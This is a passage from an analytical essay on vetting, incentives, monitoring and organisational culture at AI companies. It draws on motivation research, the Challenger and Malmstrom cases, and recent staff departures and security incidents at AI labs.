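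An employer should clearly use the information it is entitled to see, but it is much less clear that stricter psychiatric screening would prevent such attacks. The panel knew whom to investigate and could search his past for warnings. An employer has to compare thousands of people, many of whom have had psychiatric treatment and almost none of whom will hurt anyone. If treatment puts their jobs at risk, some will avoid it, and the employer will know even less about them.

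In 2009, after the accusations against Ivins had become public, a body that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended against a formal national reliability program for scientists who work with dangerous pathogens. It had found little evidence that such programs could predict who would misuse a pathogen, and it worried that they would drive good researchers out of the field.

### Screening for malevolent traits

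David Althaus and Tobias Baumann proposed a narrower kind of screening in *Reducing Long-term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020). They were concerned that people with strong traits of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and sadism could do enormous harm if they controlled a government or a powerful technology such as advanced AI. They recommended research into measures that are hard to manipulate, since a clever and malevolent person can easily lie on a questionnaire.

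The proposal makes most sense for senior executives. A company chooses few of them, so it can spend months on each candidate and interview people who worked under that candidate years ago. Former subordinates are useful because a manipulative person has less reason to charm them than to charm a board. The base-rate problem remains, but if a test wrongly flags two of 20 candidates, the board can investigate both properly.

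However, it is unclear who would screen a founder, since founders usually have their posts before a board exists that could object. The test would also miss most of the people this debate concerns. For example, a researcher may be warm, modest and kind and still hide a bad result to stop a rival she sincerely considers more dangerous.

### Vetting at AI companies

AI companies have the most reason to vet people who can reach a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that an attacker who obtained them would have an almost unrestrained ability to abuse the model. The steps it recommends companies take right away include reducing the number of people with access and setting up insider threat programs, which look for signs that staff may be stealing or sabotaging. Given the calculation about 1,000 people,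 reducing access is the more dependable of the two.

Companies also need to protect knowledge that researchers carry in their heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends dividing this knowledge so that few people know all of it. It sets out five levels of security, with formal controls on insiders at the third. The top two are meant to defend against the most capable governments and may require intensive vetting and isolated facilities. RAND acknowledges that these two levels would involve major sacrifices.

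Several proposals would vet people more thoroughly the more access they have. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes only basic checks for most employees, covering their legal status and official watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons would face questions about their ties to certain countries. The few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would go through something close to a government security clearance, which also considers whether debts make them vulnerable.

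False alarms are more manageable if a company tests only the staff who handle its models' weights. A test that wrongly flags 10% of people would flag about 500 of a company's 5,000 staff, but only about five of the 50 who handle the weights. The company can investigate five cases carefully and move someone to other work without treating them as guilty.

The SL5 Task Force, which is writing a security standard for the most sensitive AI systems, would also repeat the checks, from every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs in its scheme to every 13 months for the most sensitive. It would add extra checks if monitoring turned up a problem. In *Open questions*, the group asks whether private companies can vet people well enough without the government's help.

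The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence, energy and intelligence officials in June to develop partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. Those partnerships may include help with vetting staff. But they aim to secure the most advanced American AI technology, so agencies may have little interest in whether an evaluator tells the truth about a failed test.

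In 2025 OpenAI introduced fingerprint scans and "information tenting", which allows only people admitted to a project to discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. But *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a 2026 Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code store could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls.

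In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. NDTV reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

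The courts have yet to decide that case, so it can't establish that OpenAI's vetting failed. But it illustrates why a single check at hiring is inadequate, because a new job offer or friend can change an employee's loyalties years later. In a similar case at Google, a jury in January 2026 convicted a former employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology to benefit China.

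Staff can also give secrets away without being dishonest. In its training sessions, OpenAI describes a spy who befriends an employee at a playground, regularly turning up with a child and asking about the employee's work. Screening for good character would not help much, since a friendly and trusting employee may be the easiest target. A short warning about the trick would probably help more.

### Authority under the EU AI Act

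The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products.

The rule is practical because an employer can check competence and training far more easily than honesty, and can grant authority itself. Authority is at least as important as character when an overseer wants to switch something off. But an overseer who has competence, training and authority may still prefer to say nothing. The rule applies to organisations that use AI systems, so it does not determine whom an AI company appoints to test a new model before release.

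### What vetting does to privacy and dissent

Careful vetting requires an employer to learn things most people would rather keep private. In California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant's background must explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. An expert on economic espionage, cited by Just Security, told the Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate its assessment of whether they are a spy.

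Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation, and that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few sensitive jobs. Either change would make spies easier to exclude. But innocent people couldn't correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name, unless they had a right to appeal to somebody who could see the evidence.

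Foreign researchers have the most to lose from restrictions based on nationality. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. The company could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. A permanent rule like this would remove many careful people from safety work without any evidence against them. Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct instead.

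Vetting can also silence people who object to how a company behaves. Insider threat programs often look for employees who are unhappy, read files outside their own project or talk to outsiders. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about how easily China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with some board members. Other employees had also warned OpenAI's leaders. An employer that valued security would want more people like them, but a manager who resented the criticism could call them disloyal.

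The engineer with the four odd runs would face the same problem. She opened a log without being asked to. If she copies the results and asks to speak to an outside evaluator, her behavior will look to a security officer much like preparation to steal data. If the company divides its projects strictly enough, she will never see the log. A company can reduce this danger by giving a few evaluators broad access and letting them contact outside assessors without a manager's permission. People whose releases the evaluators might delay should not decide the evaluators' clearance.

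## Whether rewards and monitoring weaken good motives

Monitoring can reduce the care a company hired someone for, a problem called crowding out. For example, an engineer who has to explain to a security officer why she opened a log may not open the next one. If crowding out is common, hiring careful people and controlling them work against each other, and an employer has to decide which to rely on. Otherwise, the employer can do both.

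Motivation is fixed in Besley and Ghatak's model, but a small change adds crowding out. In the earlier example, success was worth 0.8 to the employer and 0.4 to the worker, and the worker's effort equalled 0.4 plus her bonus. The best bonus, 0.2, gave the employer an expected gain of 0.36, compared with 0.32 without a bonus.

Suppose that the offer of any bonus lowers the value she puts on success from 0.4 to 0.1. The same bonus of 0.2 then produces an effort of 0.3, less than she gave without a bonus. Even the best bonus, now 0.35, leaves the employer with a gain of only 0.20. The employer does better to offer no bonus unless she still values success at more than about 0.33 after the offer.

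The damage is greater where the company cannot see results, because effort then depends only on how much the worker cares. If a bonus for some other task cut the engineer's concern from 0.4 to 0.1, her chance of explaining the four odd runs would fall from 40% to 10%.

Crowding out is easy to confuse with the multitask problem, in which a speed bonus draws effort away from safety even though the engineer cares about safety as much as before. A company could tell them apart by withdrawing the bonus. Effort should return to safety if the bonus had only diverted it, but might not if the bonus had weakened the engineer's motive.

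### How a reward could weaken a motive

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed one explanation in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003). An employer often knows something the worker does not, such as how dull a task is or how likely she is to fail at it. If a manager offers a new engineer $5,000 to review old test logs, the engineer may conclude that nobody does it willingly, or that the manager doubts she would do it properly without the money. The bonus may still get the logs reviewed this year, but she will expect the work to be tedious next year and want another $5,000 to do it.

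*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) examines how payment can weaken the reputation people gain from doing good. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 engineers care enough to read old logs in their own time, and the other 80 don't. Anyone who sees an engineer reading logs then knows that she cares. Suppose this reputation is worth $2,000 to her. The company starts paying $1,000 for the work, and 30 indifferent engineers join in. Only 20 of the 50 readers now care, so colleagues give each of them a 40% chance of caring, and the reputation is worth $800. With the payment, she gets $1,800, which is $200 less than before, so she will stop if she was only just willing to read the logs.

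A payment of $1,500 would more than make up for the loss, as long as it did not attract many more indifferent readers. Secrecy would also make up for it, because an engineer whose work nobody can see has no reputation to lose. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this in 2009 by asking people to do a dull task to raise money for charity. Payment made people work harder in private but had little effect when others would learn how much they had done.

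Payment may also lead people to treat a duty as a transaction. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported in 1997 that 51% of residents in parts of Switzerland would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, but only 25% would when the surveyors offered compensation. Many residents had apparently seen accepting the site as a civic duty, and the offer led them to consider whether the payment was high enough.

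### Fines for late parents

The best-known evidence comes from parents who were late to collect their children. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind if a parent came late, but the contracts specified no consequence for lateness.

After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were ten or more minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

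Before the fine, those six centres averaged 8 late arrivals per centre per week. The average rose to 16 during the 12 weeks of the fine and to 19 in the four weeks after the centres abolished it. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

The usual interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher late, and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which nobody's motives change. Parents were careful at first because they didn't know whether the owner would expel a child whose parents were often late. When the owner announced a fine of 10 shekels, they could infer that expulsion was unlikely, so they became less careful.

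This explanation fits the data well. Lateness rose over three or four weeks, as if parents were testing the limits, and it stayed high after the fine ended because they still knew the owner was lenient. The guilt explanation requires the further assumption that parents' sense of duty does not return once the fine ends.

The two explanations have different consequences for an AI company. If a $500 fine for skipping a test destroys an evaluator's sense of duty, the company should avoid such fines. If she only infers from the fine that $500 is the worst penalty she faces, the company could keep it and make clear that it will dismiss people who repeatedly skip tests.

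### A fine that worked

Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, introduced fines for late pickups at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pickups fell almost 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

They credit the design of the town's fine. The town consulted parents and others affected before it acted. It explained the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, although the overtime had cost about €9,000 a year. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

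The town introduced every feature at once and had no comparison group, so nobody knows which feature mattered. Before the fine, only about 0.6% of pickups there were late, compared with roughly 5% in Haifa, so the families affected by the fine may have been quite different. Still, if the leniency explanation is right, the threat of exclusion should help, because no parent could conclude that a fine was the worst that could happen.

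In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. In the initial results, people expected to be late less when there was a fine, and the researchers did not find the predicted change in moral judgments of lateness. But people may be bad at predicting what they would do when a meeting runs over and the fine is only $2.70.

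### Puzzles in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested crowding out more often than economists, usually with games and puzzles. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle, some of them for a reward. The experimenter then makes an excuse to leave the room and secretly measures how long each person keeps working on the puzzle when no reward is offered.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis of how rewards affect the time people choose to spend on a task once the rewards stop. Rewards for completing the task reduced this time by 0.36 standard deviations, and rewards for doing it well reduced it by 0.28. A reduction of 0.36 means that the average rewarded person spends less free time on the task than about 64% of people who had expected no reward. Praise increased this time by 0.33, and unexpected rewards made almost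 no difference.

Deci and Ryan explain these results by people's need to feel competent and in control of their own actions. Praise shows people that they are good at something. A promised prize can too, but it also pressures them to do what the experimenter wants.

Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who had reviewed much of the same research in 1994, concluded that rewards did little harm overall. Deci and colleagues objected that the review included dull tasks, in which people had little interest to lose. The objection is reasonable, but because much safety testing is dull, it also limits what an employer can learn from the experiments.

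The experiments also measured what people did after the rewards had stopped, but a company that pays its evaluators every month wants to know how well they work while it is paying them. Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford examined performance in a 2014 meta-analysis of four decades of research on more than 200,000 people. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not people also had incentives, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. It predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity.

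In the meta-analysis, intrinsic motivation predicted performance less strongly when pay depended directly on performance. This could happen without any loss of motivation, so it isn't necessarily crowding out. Suppose motivated evaluators check 30 logs a week and indifferent ones check 10. If a bonus brings everyone up to 30, motivation no longer predicts performance, although nobody's motivation has fallen and the company gets more work. The meta-analysis therefore gives stronger evidence that good motives remain useful alongside incentives than that incentives destroy them.

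### The hidden costs of control

Monitoring and minimum standards might cause more resentment than a bonus does. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game in which one player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to the other, the principal, who received two points for each one given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum amount or let the agent give any amount.

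Agents gave an average of 23 points when the principal left them free to choose and 17.5 when the principal demanded at least 10. Most agents gave less when the principal set this minimum, and those who reacted badly tended to see it as a sign of distrust. With a minimum of 20, the averages were close, because a purely selfish agent would give nothing without a minimum and the higher one got more out of such agents. Agents did not react in the same way when the experimenters set the minimum, presumably because it no longer showed what the principal thought of them.

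The original finding that control backfires overall looks fragile. In a 2012 paper, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported repeating the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants. They again found that some agents gave less under control, but the loss was usually too small to cancel what the principal gained from selfish agents.

The more people a company hires who do careful work without being asked, the less it can gain by requiring and monitoring that work, and the more it can lose. Suppose 90 of a company's 100 engineers each spend 10 hours a month checking odd results without being asked, and the other ten spend none. A new rule requires everyone to spend at least four hours and record them on a timesheet. The ten add 40 hours in total. If the 90 resent the timesheet and each do one hour less, the company loses 90 hours, for a net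 loss of 50. If they each do only 20 minutes less, it loses 30 hours, for a net gain of 10.

The same calculation does not apply to stealing a model, because a single thief can do all the harm. The company should accept monitoring that annoys 99 engineers if it stops one thief, at least as long as the annoyed engineers don't leave.

### Mixed motives at West Point

Applicants to AI companies often want both to make AI safe and to become rich. *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets* (Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) found that two such motives may not reinforce each other. The study followed more than 10,000 cadets at the US Army's officer academy for about a decade and compared internal motives, which concern military service itself, with instrumental ones, such as getting a better job later.

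Cadets with stronger internal motives were more likely to become officers, to stay beyond their required service and to be considered early for promotion. These advantages were smaller among cadets who also had strong instrumental motives. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mixed Motives May Mess Up Motivation*, cadets with strong motives of both kinds were less likely to graduate, and those who became officers were less likely to stay beyond the required five years.

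The cadet study does not show how rewards affect motives, because the army did not offer some cadets more money than others. Cadets who came partly for a career left sooner, perhaps because they had better options outside the army. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *Do you love what you do* (2014), a blog post for law firm managers, therefore goes too far in taking the study as a warning against communicating with staff through bonuses and raises. The results are more useful to an employer for deciding whom to hire than how to pay them, and even for hiring their use is limited, because staying in the army is different from reporting a fault.

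### Stars for hairdressers

In *No margin, no mission?* (2014), Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack compared money with recognition in a field experiment in Lusaka, Zambia. A public health organisation asked hairdressers and barbers to sell female condoms in their shops and teach customers about preventing HIV. The researchers randomly divided 205 areas, with 1,222 hairdressers and barbers, among four schemes. One group worked as volunteers. A second group kept 10% of the price of each pack, and a third kept 90%. The last group got no money, but each sale earned a star on a chart that hung in the shop.

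| Scheme | Estimated condom sales if everyone had been in it |
|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10,686 |
| 10% of the price | 11,938 |
| 90% of the price | 12,504 |
| Stars | 22,496 |

The stars more than doubled sales, and the effect lasted all year. To check whether the charts were simply good advertising, the researchers gave other shops similar charts showing average sales in the area. Those charts had no effect. The stars worked better where more neighbouring shops had them, which suggests that people wanted to impress their peers.

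Before the sales began, the organisation gave each person 12,500 kwacha to keep or share with an AIDS charity. Those who gave more than the median later sold 51% more than the average volunteer. They also responded more strongly to both money and stars, the opposite of what would happen if rewards crowded out good motives. J-PAL reports that the researchers found no evidence that money had displaced intrinsic motivation.

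This was a weak test of money's effect, however. Sales were so low that even a 90% share earned most people little, and only the poorest sold more because of it. The small payments didn't appear to crowd out good motives, but shares worth millions still could.

The stars also worked because each sale was easy to count and nearly every sale did some good. Like a cash bonus, a public chart of anomalies investigated would reward an AI company's evaluators for choosing easy ones. Recognition therefore has the same multitask problem as cash, though it avoids cash's other drawback.

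### When crowding out appears

Small payments for work that people already do willingly seem to carry the most risk. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini sent pairs of Israeli school pupils door to door to collect for charity. Pairs who only heard a speech about the importance of the work collected 239 shekels on average. Other pairs heard the speech and were also promised a bonus equal to a percentage of what they collected, paid by the researchers and not from the donations. Those promised 1% collected 154 shekels on average, and those promised 10% collected 219.

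Blood donation shows how far results can change outside such settings. Early student surveys discussed by Deschamps and Pénin suggested that moderate payments would reduce the supply of blood and larger ones would increase it again. But Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reported in 2013 that, in field studies, 18 of 19 incentives, such as gift cards, had increased actual donations.

Studies of public service jobs also show little sign of severe crowding out. Teachers in Rwanda taught better under a performance contract and were no more likely to leave, and cameras improved attendance in Rajasthan. These workers were already paid, so a bonus did not change the nature of their relationship with their employer in the way that a fine changed parents' relationship with day-care centres in Haifa. The bonuses may also have weakened workers' motives while still improving results overall.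 Few of these studies withdrew the incentive afterwards, so weakened motives could easily have gone undetected.

Rewards are therefore most likely to weaken good motives substantially when people act from duty or interest, the reward is small, and the employer introduces it in a way that suggests distrust. Much of an AI evaluator's ordinary work is more like the Rwandan teachers' work than the pupils' charity collection, because she expects to be paid for it. Her two days on the four odd runs are closer to the charity collection, because she would do that work without anyone asking.

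### Rewarding AI developers for accountability

In *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024), Nguyen, Lins and colleagues apply Deci and Ryan's theory to people who build AI. They focus on developers who explain and justify their decisions before anyone demands it, for example by documenting why they chose their training data.

They predict that rewarding such behavior will make developers feel more competent and more in control, that sanctions will do the reverse, and that developers with more intrinsic motivation will take more responsibility unprompted. They also reviewed 24 studies of sanctions for AI accountability, such as fines and public criticism, and found no agreement on which to use. They suggest bug bounties, which pay people who find and report faults, as a promising reward. Twitter ran one in 2021 for bias in an algorithm.

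The paper describes research in progress and has no data from developers. The planned experiment would give developers hypothetical scenarios with and without rewards and sanctions. It would therefore measure what people say they would do, as the online version of the day-care study did.

The prediction about rewards is also more optimistic than the evidence behind it. Nguyen and colleagues limit it to rewards that put no pressure on people, but a bug bounty promises money for a result. In the 1999 meta-analysis they cite, such rewards reduced voluntary work on interesting tasks. A bounty is probably safe for outsiders, who had no duty to look for faults. Offering the same bounty to the company's own engineers might suggest that looking for faults is optional.

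The prediction that sanctions weaken good motives is more plausible for honest mistakes than for fraud. If a company punishes an engineer for documenting a decision that turned out badly, she will document less next time. But an engineer who has never considered falsifying a test result has no reason to feel insulted by a rule against it.

### What a company can combine

An AI company can probably pay its staff well through salary and ordinary equity without making careful people less careful, because that pay does not depend on each careful act. Equity still creates a conflict of interest, even for people who care about safety as much as before.

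Paying $1,000 for each anomaly is riskier, because it would favor easy anomalies and put a price on something that the best engineers consider part of the job. A company that wants them to read more logs could give them two days a month to do it, so that they don't have to use their weekends, without suggesting that they need a bribe. It could also publicly thank an engineer for unusually good work or give her an unexpected bonus, since neither praise nor surprise rewards reduced motivation in Deci and colleagues' experiments. Bonuses given every quarter would not work the same way, because staff would soon expect them.

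Awards for whistleblowers are large, so colleagues may assume that anyone who reports a fault is after the money. Bénabou and Tirole's reasoning supports keeping both the report and the award confidential, so that a conscientious engineer can offset a $400,000 loss on her shares without looking greedy.

Checks offend people less when they apply to everyone and their purpose is clear. If an outside standard requires two people to approve every copy of a model, an engineer has little reason to think her manager suspects her. Having someone else repeat an evaluator's tests can strengthen the evaluator's motivation if she sees the results and can learn from them, as the heart surgeons in Pennsylvania apparently did. She would take the same results quite differently if she first heard of them in a disciplinary meeting.

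An AI company should accept more resentment of monitoring where one person could do enormous harm, and less where it relies on many people to notice problems. For example, it might record every attempt to copy a model's weights, including attempts by executives, but let any evaluator read test logs without giving a reason.

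## Whether good motives survive inside an AI company

On the third view of AI safety, an engineer's surroundings decide what she does, whatever her motives and however the company pays her. She may have permission to read any test log, but her manager has a launch date and her colleagues have seen odd results before. On this view, an AI company that replaced its whole staff with more careful people would soon release much the same models on much the same dates.

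The strongest part of this case concerns competition, because competition can defeat good motives even in the people at the top.

### How careful leaders end up racing

Suppose the leaders of two AI companies care only about preventing a disaster. Each can build a powerful new model now or wait until researchers understand it better. One of them estimates the chance of a disaster.

| | The rival waits | The rival builds |
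|---|---|---|
| Her company waits | 2% | 20% |
| Her company builds | 8% | 14% |

A company leader who thinks her rival is reckless would rather join the race than let the rival build the model alone. If the rival has a 50% chance of waiting, building and waiting carry the same 11% risk for her. If she thinks the chance is any lower, she builds. The rival's leader thinks the same about her, so both build and accept a 14% risk, although both would have preferred 2%.

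A leader who cared twice as much about disasters would make the same choice, because every figure in the table would matter twice as much to her. She could change her mind if she had reliable evidence that the rival was waiting, or if she thought the rival was as careful as her own company. In the second case, she would expect an 8% risk whoever built the model, so she would gain nothing by racing.

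Real executives describe a similar trap. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. But AI companies fear that such an agreement could cause antitrust trouble, and Chinese start-ups with competitive models might not join it.

### The Challenger launch

Standards can fall without anyone deciding to lower them. For example, a team might hold back a new model only if it has over 50% more odd test runs than the last one. The team could then accept 4 odd runs in the first model and 6, 9, 13, 19 and 28 in the next five. That is a sevenfold increase, and nobody has broken the rule. An engineer who joins for the sixth model learns that the fifth had 19 odd runs, so 28 does not alarm her much.

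The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this pattern at NASA. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared the rubber rings in the boosters' joints would not seal in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice. In a private discussion, one Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

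In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules. She had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, starting in 1981. Each time, they studied the damage, decided that the joint still had enough margin, and let the shuttle fly again. They came to expect damage that the design was never meant to allow, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

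In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam damaged its wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had learned to treat it as a maintenance problem. The pattern returned 17 years after the first loss, even though NASA had changed its managers and procedures, which is good evidence that it didn't depend on a few bad people.

But the Thiokol engineers' concern did survive inside their company. They objected, with evidence, the night before the launch, and lost the argument because they had no authority to stop it. Challenger is therefore a better argument for giving careful people a veto than for no longer trying to hire them. Some of the engineers also felt that they had to prove the launch unsafe, when NASA would normally have expected its contractors to prove it safe. The burden of proof matters at an AI company too, because an engineer with four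 unexplained test runs can't prove that a model is dangerous.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

The missile officers who cheated on their proficiency tests at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had all passed the military's checks for nuclear work. The base had roughly 190 launch officers (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cheating at Malmstrom*, 2014). Investigators eventually implicated 100 officers and cleared nine of them (US Air Force, *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials*, 2014). Nearly half of the base's launch officers had apparently cheated or known about it and said nothing.

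The officers were competent. The pass mark was 90%, and General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the force, said none of them needed the answers to pass. When the Air Force ordered a retest that January, 97% of the first 100 people to take it passed, which matched the historical average, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. But commanders sometimes based promotions on the scores alone, so officers felt they needed 100% every month. In a report quoted by the Observer-Reporter, investigators accused leaders of pressing young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" ways of getting them.

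In *A year later*, Lowther (2015) adds that many officers had come to think of missile work as a dead end. He served on the investigating team, and current and former officers told him that tighter inspections had helped motivate the cheating. The Air Force had responded to earlier mistakes by adding checks when its crews were already short-staffed.

The officers' silence may be more worrying than their cheating. Investigators found messages going back to November 2011 only because they were searching officers' phones in a drug case. If each of 91 people had an independent 5% chance of reporting what they knew, the chance that none would report it is under 1%. The officers were evidently influencing one another, so adding a few more honest ones might not have helped.

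The Air Force removed nine leaders, none of whom had taken part in the cheating, and accepted the resignation of the base's wing commander. It also began to grade the tests pass or fail, and later replaced them with extra simulator practice. That removed the reason to cheat, so Malmstrom supports the case for better incentives as well as the case that organisation matters most. Individuals may still have mattered, since four officers were at the centre of the ring and Wilson said his investigators had found no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases, where commanders also demanded perfection. However, when a reporter asked whether investigators had asked people at those bases if they had ever cheated, he did not answer directly.

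### Bankers tossing coins

Nobody knows how Malmstrom's officers would have behaved in a different job. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, a 2014 experiment by Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, came closer to answering this kind of question by changing only what people were thinking about. The researchers recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked half of them about their work and the other half about matters such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. A winning toss was worth about $20, but people received their winnings only if they did at least as well as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

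Honest people should report winning about half of their coin tosses. Bankers who had answered the ordinary questions reported winning 51.6%, which is close to that. Those who had been thinking about work reported 58.2%, and Cohn and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of them had cheated. Questions about work had no clear effect on 133 employees from other industries, and questions about banking did not make 222 students less honest. The bankers were randomly assigned to think about work or not, so the difference between the two groups could not come from the kind of person who goes into banking.

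This result would strongly support the third view if it were reliable. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with 768 bankers in Asia Pacific and the Middle East, six times the original sample. They reported in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019) that the bankers showed some dishonesty, but that thinking about work did not significantly increase it.

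The second experiment does not prove that the first was wrong, because different banks may have different cultures. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that the researchers approached 27 financial institutions and only two, both commercial banks, agreed to take part. Banks that suspected a problem had good reason to refuse. The top reward was also lower, at $140 instead of $200, and the Middle Eastern bankers may not have been thinking about work any more than the others were. Still, the claim that workplace culture can suppress employees' honesty rests on 128 people at a single bank.

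### When a good cause becomes an excuse

A mission may not protect people against a bad culture. List and Momeni found in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* that a good cause can make misconduct more common. They hired temporary workers online and told some of them about the company's social responsibility, meaning the good it did for others. In the working paper, which covers more than 3,000 workers, this message increased the number who neglected the job they were paid for by 20%. The published version covers more than 1,500 workers and reports a 24% increase. If 20 workers in every 100 would have shirked anyway, a 24% increase would raise that to about 25.

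List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. According to Chicago Booth, workers who knew their employer was donating to UNICEF thought better of themselves, and so felt freer to cut corners on a tedious task.

An engineer at an AI company could easily excuse leaving one log unread because she turned down an easier job to help make AI safe and has worked every weekend this month. However, the workers in the experiment had not chosen the cause, and their employer was the one being generous. The hairdressers in Lusaka who gave most to charity also sold the most condoms, which is the opposite of licensing. A mission that the company merely announces may do more harm than one its staff already held when they joined.

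### OpenAI's departures and exit agreements

Staff have been leaving OpenAI over safety for years. Safety was the main reason Anthropic's founders left in 2021, though some former employees told Nolan that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also contributed. The founders clearly still cared about safety after their time at OpenAI, but they had lost their influence over the company.

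In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and he returned within days. Brookings cites the episode as an example of the power of AI researchers, but they used that power against the people whose job was to oversee the company. The crisis also put at risk a deal in which staff expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. They probably acted out of a mix of loyalty to Altman, fear that the company would collapse and concern for their shares.

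In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

The public also learned that month that OpenAI's exit agreements asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had tried to change the company from within, refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not enforce the promises.

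Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese account of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of AI companies. But he could not have known that when he refused. An employee with $2 million in vested shares would have had to assume that criticism might cost them the full amount. The agreements also made it harder for careful people to choose an employer well, because those who had left for good reasons could not tell applicants why.

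### The protests of 2026

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on safety research. When he started, the job felt much like other mathematical research. According to the Chinese account, he decided to leave Anthropic after talking to its head of research about the plans for the following year. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts about leaving.

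Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He stayed at the company, so that belief alone does not make someone leave.

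Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, who had both worked on safety at Google DeepMind, announced their departures within a week of Coxon's. Engels had left three weeks earlier, so Coxon can't have prompted him to leave. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI so he could join METR, the nonprofit evaluator.

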